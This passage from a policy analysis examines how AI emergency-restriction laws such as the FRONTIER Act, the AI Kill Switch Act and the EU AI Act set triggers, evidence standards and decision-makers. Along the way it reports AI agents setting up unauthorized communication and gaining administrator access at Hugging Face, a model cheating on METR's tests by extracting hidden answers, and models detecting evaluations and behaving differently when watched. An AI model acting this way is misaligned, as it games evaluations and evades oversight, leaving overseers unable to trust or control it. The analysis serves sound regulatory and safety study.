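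But the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and the staff who saw the messages might not have recognized them as reportable. If they had reported them, Commerce would have learned that agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet, but the report would have shown no victim and no obvious way for this to cause a billion-dollar loss. Commerce could have asked questions but could hardly have issued an emergency order, so officials needed a lighter restriction with a lower trigger.

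### Lighter and heavier restrictions

A graduated rule provides several restrictions of increasing severity. Lieu's office promotes the Kill Switch Act as a graduated response that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could start by making a company limit access, reduce a system's computing or disable one capability.

The bill's wording is weaker than these descriptions. The gradual steps appear in the part on the technical abilities companies must maintain, and the Secretary only has to consider requiring them. They include throttling (slowing the system down or giving it less computing), disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The section on emergency orders refers to a shorter list: stopping the system from answering,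 ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. The Secretary could probably still order throttling, because the shorter list is not exhaustive, but a company might be unable to comply if no regulation had required it to build the controls.

The bill includes gradual steps, but it does not let the Secretary order the first, mild one any earlier than a shutdown. The bill's framework applies on "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, a much lower condition than an incident that has already occurred, but this phrase concerns what companies must be able to do. A one-sentence change would let the Secretary order the mild step earlier and make the bill far more useful against a danger that officials can see coming.

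The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue more precise orders. A restriction can apply only to certain people, uses or channels of access, and it can depend on whether a stated safeguard is present. An order could stop unvetted customers from using a model for cybersecurity work until the model's filters block a known jailbreak, without restricting anyone else. Such an order would resemble the list of approved users that Commerce used to partly restore access to Mythos 5 in June.

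Even the narrowest of these orders requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Below that level, the bill relies mainly on assessments of the very large developers. The new Under Secretary for AI Security may demand an extra assessment at any time. If the licensed outside body decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the outside body has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended repair.

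Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of outside verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to close safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Hugging Face case supports that request. In late May, officials might have been able to justify briefly halting the affected training runs while OpenAI investigated, but they probably could not have justified a finding that more than 50 people were in danger.

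### Why heavier steps should require more

A mistaken shutdown does more harm than a mistaken limit on use, so officials should be surer of the danger before they order one. Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of harm if it were dangerous. Limiting its use would prevent 60 percent of that harm, and shutting it down would prevent all of it. If the model were harmless, the limit would cost $10 million and the shutdown $400 million.

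Limiting use is then worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 1.6 percent (10/610). Shutting the model down instead adds $390 million to the cost of a mistake and prevents another $400 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only above about 49 percent (390/790). If a shutdown were the only restriction available, the threshold would be about 29 percent (400/1,400). Having the milder option lets officials act on much weaker evidence and shut down fewer harmless models.

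These benefits depend on the limit working. If it prevented only 10 percent of the harm, the threshold for a shutdown would fall to about 30 percent (390/1,290), almost the same as with no limit. Throttling might help a good deal with a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous advice, but it might only delay the harm from a system that is copying itself to other computers.

There are similar reasons to require more people to agree to a heavier step. Officials can quickly undo a three-day limit on new accounts, but a shutdown may interrupt a hospital's records or a utility's repairs. The threat of one also gives an official more leverage over a company. Thierer considers the Kill Switch Act's power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency, and requiring wider agreement for a shutdown would answer part of that concern. An invented rule might look like this:

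| Condition | Restriction | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| A listed warning incident, even without harm | Halt the affected activity for 72 hours and preserve the records | One designated official |
| A credible risk of serious harm | Limit certain users, uses or capabilities | The head of the agency |
| Serious harm that is continuing, or an imminent risk of catastrophe | Suspend or shut down the model | The head of the agency and a second body |

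The Kill Switch Act's idea of a backup would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown (the last row) if customers could switch to an earlier version of the model. Officials could then reasonably order a shutdown on weaker evidence.

### When a ladder is too slow

Critics of graduated rules worry that officials will still be applying the mildest restriction when they need the strictest. In July, OpenAI's agents restored their unauthorized means of communication by the 8th, entered Hugging Face on the 11th and had administrator-level access by the 12th. Imposing a limit, waiting for the results and then writing a new finding would have taken officials longer than the attack lasted. Under the FRONTIER Act, three weeks could pass after the outside body decides that its earlier approval no longer holds before it judges the developer's response. A mild first step can also alert a thief or malicious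 user and leave them time to move copies of the model elsewhere.

This is a good argument against making officials try every lower step first, and neither bill requires that. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may order an immediate shutdown if the incident is serious and urgent enough. The FRONTIER Act allows an emergency order even when a repair is possible, and the Secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too close. A graduated rule should also let officials skip steps, but require a written explanation whenever they do.

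The rule could also make escalation the default. After a warning incident, for example, the 72-hour halt could become a suspension unless the developer showed that it had regained control. The restriction would then stay in place during any delay, so the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, would have a reason to produce it quickly. But a harmless model could stay suspended because its developer cannot prove that it poses no danger, so the rule should specify what proof is enough.

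Even an official who acts within an hour may be too late to stop agents that work around the clock. OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". For this kind of danger, the company itself probably has to automate the first step. Monitoring software could stop a test as soon as a model reached a system outside the test, and officials could then decide whether to resume it.

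## Setting the standard of evidence

The example ladder of restrictions used conditions such as "a credible risk of serious harm", which do not specify how sure officials must be. The drafter has to decide that, and also which side loses if the evidence is still inconclusive when a decision is due. In legal terms, the drafter must set the standard of proof and assign the burden of proof.

### From "cannot rule out" to proof of harm

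The table runs from the standard that makes a restriction easiest to impose to the one that makes it hardest.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Who loses if nobody knows | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | Nothing yet excludes the danger | The developer | Company policies that add safeguards as a precaution |
| Credible risk | Specific facts make the danger a realistic possibility | The official, until such facts appear | The AI Kill Switch Act's rules on what companies must prepare for |
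| More likely than not | The probability of danger is above 50 percent | The official | Most American civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing | The danger is highly probable | The official | The FRONTIER Act's rule for suing a licensed verifier |
| Proof of harm | Harm has happened and the model caused it | The official | The AI Kill Switch Act's item on deaths and economic damage |

The choice of standard matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a developer's biology tests leave it unclear whether a new model could guide a novice through making a weapon. The model stays restricted under "cannot rule out" until the developer produces better evidence, whereas under "more likely than not" it stays on sale until the official produces better evidence. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to produce that evidence quickly, as does a halt that escalates by default.

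No test can exclude every way of drawing a dangerous ability out of a model, so no developer could meet a literal "cannot rule out" standard. AI companies could accept this standard in 2025 because they used it to add safeguards to models they kept selling. For a suspension, the drafter should state what evidence would satisfy the standard. For example, it might be enough that two outside teams with full access to the model spend six weeks trying to get the dangerous help from it and fail.

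The burden of proof can also shift from the official to the developer. An official might first have to show a credible risk, and the developer would then have 30 days to show that the danger is absent or that its safeguards contain it. The rule needs to define "credible", because otherwise one official might accept a single alarming anecdote while another might wait for a laboratory result.

### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

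Karnofsky proposes a test for expensive safeguards: they should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, and the cost should include the benefits that people lose while they wait. This leads to a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is dangerous and nobody acts, *r* the share of that loss a restriction would avert, and *C* the cost of the restriction. On average, restricting the model averts *prL*. That exceeds the cost when

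*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Suppose a suspension would cost $2 billion in lost sales and delayed benefits, and the feared loss is $100 billion. The suspension would avert only half of that loss, because stolen copies or rival models might still cause the rest. Officials should then suspend the model if they think the chance that it is dangerous is greater than 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4 percent.

The earlier threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), included the cost of a restriction only when the model turned out to be harmless, but here the developer and its customers lose $2 billion whether or not the model is harmful. With these figures, the earlier method would give 3.8 percent instead of 4, so the two methods give similar results when the feared loss is much larger than the cost.

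The threshold also depends heavily on the other inputs. If the suspension averted only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If officials could still avert half the loss by restricting a few kinds of user, at a cost of $200 million, it would fall to 0.4 percent.

### What a warning from a test means

Suppose officials have a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, and that 2 percent of all models are dangerous. A flagged model then has about a 27 percent chance of being dangerous, which is much lower than many people would expect. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged models are dangerous.

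A flagged model has a 27 percent chance of being dangerous, well above the 4 percent threshold, so the case for suspending it is strong. But an official who must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous would have to leave all 67 flagged models on sale. The next table applies four rules to the same 1,000 models, using the costs and losses from the first calculation.

| Rule | Dangerous models suspended | Safe models suspended | Cost | Loss averted |
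|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend unless tests rule out the danger completely | 20 | 980 | $2,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Suspend after one flag | 18 | 49 | $134 billion | $900 billion |
| Suspend if danger is more likely than not, using one test | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Suspend if danger is more likely than not, using two tests | About 16 | About 2 | About $37 billion | About $810 billion |

The literal "cannot rule out" rule causes twice as much loss as it prevents, because it also restricts every safe model. "More likely than not" has no effect with one test but works well with two. The last row assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent. A second flag then raises the probability of danger to 87 percent, and a clean second result lowers it to 3.7 percent, just under the threshold for acting. If the second test takes three weeks, officials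 could reasonably suspend the model until it is finished and then decide.

The result also depends on the starting estimate that 2 percent of models are dangerous, and nobody knows the true share. If only 2 in 1,000 were dangerous, a flagged model would have about a 3.5 percent chance of being dangerous, too low to justify the suspension. If 1 in 10 were dangerous, the chance would be 67 percent, enough for either standard. Officials should therefore write down their starting estimate and their reasons for it, so that critics can dispute it.

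A legislature can keep the ordinary "more likely than not" standard and still let officials act on a 27 percent chance that a model is dangerous, by changing what the officials have to prove. They could not prove that the model is dangerous, but they could probably prove that there is at least a 10 percent chance that it is. The FRONTIER Act works in roughly this way, since it requires the Secretary of Commerce to find a "material risk" of catastrophe rather than predict one, but the bill doesn't set a percentage.

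### What the calculation leaves out

Some of these costs and losses are impossible to estimate well. In the example, a feared loss of $10 billion would put the threshold at 40 percent, while a loss of $1 trillion would put it at 0.4 percent. Two careful people could make those two estimates for the same model. The cost of a restriction is also hard to estimate, because it includes discoveries that researchers would have made with the model. Karnofsky accepts that work on AI threats will never be as rigorous as one would like, and that judgment calls about likelihood and acceptable risk will always play a large part.

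A large enough guess about the loss can justify almost any restriction. If an official fears a loss of $10 trillion, a 1 in 2,500 chance of it is enough. An official who wanted to punish a company could choose a figure high enough to justify restricting it. It would be safer for the legislature to use the formula to set a standard of evidence for each kind of restriction, and for officials to apply that standard without repeating the calculation in every case.

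The formula also assumes a single choice between acting and not acting. Officials can often wait a week for better evidence, which is sensible if the danger will not grow in the meantime but reckless if the developer is about to publish the model's weights. Averages also hide things that people care about. A society might accept greater losses than the formula would justify to avoid a disaster from which it could not recover. It might also care that the restriction would burden the developer's customers, while an attack would harm strangers.

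Finally, the rule gives developers a reason to train their next models to pass the test, because a flag will lead to a suspension. If they do, the test's old error rates no longer apply.

### How far evaluations can carry a finding

The error rates in the example are invented. Officials will rarely have real ones, because researchers would need a large set of models they already knew to be dangerous or safe to measure them. Even a skilled evaluator can struggle to give a reliable number for a single model.

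In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

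| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If a law restricted every model with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first scoring method but restricted under the other two, so whoever chose the method would in effect decide whether the law restricted the model.

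Each method has reasonable arguments for it. A model that breaks into the marking system has shown real skill, which matters if the law is meant to prevent cyberattacks. If the law concerns automated research, however, the break-in doesn't show that the model can do the task itself. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A drafter should therefore fix the scoring method before anyone runs the test, and also ask for the result under the other methods.

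Evaluators can reach a finding even when a measurement is unreliable. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An official could combine evidence in the same way, provided they explained how much weight they gave each piece.

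A harder problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, or behave well on a test of conduct because it expects an examiner to read the result. It might also misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and the test would then overstate the danger.

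*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests. The researchers gave the models 746 records of conversations and automated tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors. The models showed this ability when asked, and the study did not examine whether they use it to change their behaviour.

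The evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. Two other models with public weights showed a difference in the same direction. But these are only correlations, and *SayDo* did not find that suspicion systematically changed outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the task was a simulated test in which it was perhaps supposed to refuse, but carried out the instruction anyway.

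Experiments give stronger evidence than correlations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, altered a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such thoughts. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier research in which the size and direction of this effect varied between models. The paper also warns that what a model has learned about tests may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions them.

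If models hide their abilities during tests, a clean result loses more value than a flag does. Suppose half the dangerous models that the test would have caught in the earlier example recognized it and passed. The test would then flag 45 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent. A flagged model would still have about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, which is enough to act on, but the chance for an unflagged model would rise from 0.2 percent to 1.2 percent. A second test would add little if the models recognized it too, because both tests would miss the same models.

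METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would catch worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR does not think tests before release can settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A finding that a model is safe should therefore draw on records of how it behaves inside the company as well as on its test scores.

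### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, so officials have to decide what to do before they have good evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Legislation makes the timing worse, because a major law usually takes years and the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma without recommending a policy.

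Seventeen academics made the best-known case for waiting during the dispute over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard". The academics feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Anthropic relied on the idea of marginal risk in June when it argued that other models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done.

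Bommasani and colleagues called for more transparency, for laboratory tests and real-world monitoring that would give early warning, and for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. A 2024 commentary in Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out that this blueprint is very close to an if-then commitment. It added that people should hope never to have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe, so a rule has to accept evidence about capabilities instead.

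Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured effects more than others. A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters, as nine successful launches did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded.

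Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded certainty to delay regulation. They report that five of the 17 academics, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several companies, had ties to AI or technology businesses that the 2024 article did not disclose. In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

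Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't refute the argument. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because by 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, whereas the case for catastrophic AI risk still rests largely on forecasts and test results. The history is a good reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for delay, but it is weaker evidence that a particular danger is real.

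The reply is most useful for distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge and cost much less. They list 15 measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and written shutdown procedures.

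The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. In a follow-up article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that expert disagreement about a risk can be a reason to do so faster. In an interview with his university (Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*), Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

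They still disagree about how much evidence a restriction needs, and the 2024 article doesn't define either of its main terms. A 45-day limit on one kind of request commits a government to far less than a permanent ban on a model, so even someone who accepts the principle could support the limit on weaker evidence. The formula requires a high probability when the cost is high, so it doesn't support one high standard for every restriction.

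An activation rule makes process duties more important, because a developer cannot fail a test it never runs. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer might find them. If officials bear the burden of proof and developers have no duty to test, a developer benefits from not knowing what its system can do. The rule should therefore require the tests from the start. It could also treat the capability as present if a developer skips a required test without a good reason.

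### The FRONTIER Act's rules on evidence

Under Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce needs less evidence for a provisional order than for a final one. For a provisional order, the Secretary must make a "preliminary determination" that the developer's work with a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and state the basis for it. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June contained neither.

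If the Secretary has published relevant methods, officials must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding, and attach the assessment to the finding. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without an assessment. This sequence suits the two-test example, in which officials suspend a model after the first flag and then look for confirmation.

Published methods would help with the problem METR met, because they could settle how to score cheating before anyone knew which answer would favour the developer. But the bill's emergency section does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare an assessment. Nor must the Secretary follow the assessment's result. Some freedom is reasonable, since an older method may not suit a new kind of danger. A drafter could set a deadline for publishing the methods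 and require the Secretary to explain any departure from the result.

The bill sets no level of certainty for either stage. At a hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. By contrast, someone who sues a licensed verifier over a death or serious injury must prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The bill specifies the proof needed to hold a verifier liable more exactly than the proof needed to take a model off the market.

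The licensed verifiers are also meant to supply evidence. They must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that it fails to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore take a month to reach that determination without missing the deadline. The bill doesn't state how sure the verifier must be either.

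The word "acceptable" creates a less obvious gap. The bill defines it by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier concluded that a medical research model posed an imminent risk but that its benefits were greater, it would have no duty to refer the model. The Secretary might still have wanted to act, because the Secretary's own finding concerns only the risk. A verifier that withdraws an earlier approval must send Commerce a seven-day report, which would partly close the gap because it must address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. It would be simpler to require a referral for every imminent risk and let the Secretary weigh the benefits.

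### Who produces the evidence

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models, and a bad result can prevent a release. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict of interest but often depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR had disclosed the same arrangement in an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

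METR understood informally that OpenAI would check its evaluation only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An activation rule cannot depend on evidence that the developer is allowed to withhold. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem well for very large developers, because their verifiers must send each assessment to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, and must describe any limits on their access.

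However, those developers hire their own verifiers. A verifier that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for one with a reputation for leniency. The bill would require Commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and revoke the licence of any that lost that independence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result in the separate yearly audit of large developers, but it has no such ban for verifiers and leaves the matter to Commerce's rules.

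The bill gives verifiers conflicting incentives. A verifier is immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe that it failed to foresee, which may persuade more organizations to become verifiers but removes one reason to be careful. However, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. A verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which might make it hard for Commerce to identify the serious ones.

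If Commerce assigned the verifiers and paid them from a fee on all large developers, no verifier would need to please a particular client. But the department would then have more influence over the evidence for its own orders, which would worry anyone who suspects a political motive. Government testers also have ties to the industry, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised them after the June order. Since no source of evidence is disinterested, each finding should list who ran every test it relies on, who paid for it, and who could have stopped its publication.

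## Choosing who may invoke the rule and how many must agree

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to restrict a model, even if a finding lists who ran and paid for every test. In June 2026 one cabinet member, Howard Lutnick, made that decision without needing anyone's agreement. A drafter can give the power to a different person or body, require the invoker to hear from others first, or divide the decision among several voters.

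### Four possible invokers

The comparison below describes typical cases. A minister with good technical staff may know more than a neglected agency does.

| Invoker | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or cabinet secretary | Hours | Depends on advisers | Answers to the head of government, and through them to voters | The head of government, and companies with political access |
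| Expert agency | Days or weeks | Technical staff who can see confidential results | Answers to a minister or the legislature | The companies it deals with every day, some of which may later hire its staff |
| Legislature | Months or years | Few technical staff and little access to confidential tests | Answers directly to voters | Donors, local employers and party leaders |
| Independent panel | Days or weeks | Specialists, often working part-time | Weak, because nobody elected the members | Whoever appoints them, and their own ties to industry |

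A minister can act quickly and weigh consequences that technical staff might overlook, such as an ally losing a tool it uses for cyber defence. The minister's incentives depend partly on the ministry. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so its secretary has a reason to act late. A Homeland Security secretary has a reason to act early, because the public would blame them more for an attack than for a company's lost sales. Each of the House bills of July 2026 gives the power to one of these two secretaries.

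Congress is too slow to invoke the rule itself. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can't speed things up by letting one chamber or a committee issue orders with legal force. It can still supervise whoever invokes the rule, and two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives provide for this. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to send each emergency order and the basis for it to four congressional committees within three days. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after an order but sets no deadline.

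Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary could restrict a model. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the outside verifiers and demand extra assessments, and would probably know more about the models than anyone else in government. Leaving the decision to the Secretary makes a senior politician answer for a restriction that might cost billions of dollars. But in an emergency, the Under Secretary would have to persuade someone who may not understand the evidence.

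### Consulting, referring, deciding and vetoing

Most rules involve more than one body, and a drafter can connect them in four ways.

| Provision | What it requires | Can it stop an order? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The invoker must ask for another official's view before acting | No | Both House bills |
| Duty to refer | Someone who learns of a danger must tell the invoker | No | The FRONTIER Act's verifiers |
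| Duty to decide | The invoker must answer yes or no, usually by a deadline | No | The EU's AI Office, after an alert from its scientific panel |
| Veto | The order has no force unless another body agrees | Yes | Neither House bill |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The intelligence director might know, for instance, that a foreign group was already exploiting the model. But the Homeland Security Secretary could issue the order even if both advisers objected, and the report to Congress would not have to mention their objections.

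The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Under Secretary before making a preliminary determination or a finding, and when deciding whether to lift an order. It states that the Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's "concurrence". The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, who may therefore hesitate to object to the Secretary's plans. A drafter could make consultation more useful by requiring the Under Secretary's view to be put in writing and sent to Congress with the order. A Secretary who overruled the government's expert would then have to explain why.

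A duty to refer addresses the opposite danger, that whoever can invoke the rule never hears of the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general can opt in to receive the verifiers' referrals too, so a Secretary who ignored a warning might know that officials in several states had also read it. Those officials could not restrict the model under the bill, but they could publicly question the Secretary's failure to do so.

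Neither bill requires its secretary to act, or even to respond. If a verifier reported that a model could help a terrorist kill thousands of people, the Secretary of Commerce could leave the referral unread without breaking any rule in the emergency section. The Secretary would have to report to Congress twice a year on the use of the emergency power, but the bill requires those reports to cover only orders and legal proceedings, not referrals that led to no action.

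A duty to decide would close this gap while leaving the Secretary free to refuse. The Secretary might have five days to issue an order, decline with written reasons, or name the missing evidence and a date for a decision. The duty would add work, especially if verifiers protected themselves by referring every doubtful case. A hurried refusal might also look like official approval of the model, and the developer could quote it to customers. The option to postpone reduces that problem, because officials would not have to issue an order or refuse one while tests were still running.

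Like the earlier rule that both test teams must agree, a veto prevents some false activations but also blocks some that are needed. It is therefore easier to justify for a full shutdown than for a short limit on one kind of use. The official who holds the veto should also have different interests from the official who invokes the rule. A subordinate's veto would add little protection if the invoker could replace them.

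### The European panel and the Commission

The European Union separates the people who raise the alarm about a model from those who restrict it. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had appointed 60 members.

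Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. This low standard of evidence is reasonable because an alert does not itself restrict anything.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members for an alert, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes however many people take part. If 20 members don't vote, 31 of the remaining 40 must vote yes, or about 78 percent. Only one third of the members are needed to authorize a request that the European Commission seek information from a developer.

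The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and either start measures or close the case. But it can extend this deadline by asking the panel for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request to seek information, but not when it closes an alert.

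Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, an alert can lead to an evaluation by the AI Office after it consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Act allows fines for ignoring such a request. Oddly, Article 93 attaches a more specific condition to the milder step. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal request need only be "necessary and appropriate".

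Article 93 also allows a negotiated settlement. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic had no such written settlement to rely on when it was negotiating with the Commerce Department about Fable 5 in June.

The panel is not the only body that can start a case, and it cannot veto the outcome. The Commission's powers over these providers began to apply on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The panel later contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel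 holds second regular meeting* (2026), published in late November, describes this work but does not mention any qualified alert. The panel's known role so far has been to advise on investigations.

In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the Commission to go further and use the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to removal from the market. Uuk also cites a Financial Times report that Brussels is seeking a global agreement on AI and has so far failed to persuade President Trump. The Commission may be reluctant to withdraw an American company's leading product while it needs the US government's cooperation.

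The Commission also has some influence over the panel because it appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms. A member who wants a second term has a reason not to embarrass the Commission. However, the regulation lets it dismiss members only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality. Formally, these experts have more protection from dismissal than Congress can now give the head of an American regulator.

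### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of an independent invoker

Critics of giving one cabinet secretary the power might prefer a commission whose members the President could remove only for misconduct. Congress could create such commissions for most of the last century, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection from removal was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it.

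The ruling reaches well beyond one agency. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* describes it as applying to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Texas Standard lists other bodies whose independence is now in doubt, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which protects the public from dangerous goods. That commission is probably the closest existing model for a body that takes unsafe AI systems off the market. An order suspending an AI system is almost certainly an exercise of executive power, so a President could probably remove anyone with authority to issue one.

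The decision does not weaken the two House bills, because a President could already dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, but it removes the most obvious alternative to them. It also makes the FRONTIER Act's limit on the President less reassuring. The bill bars even the President from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk outside its procedure, but a President could replace a Secretary who refused to use that procedure.

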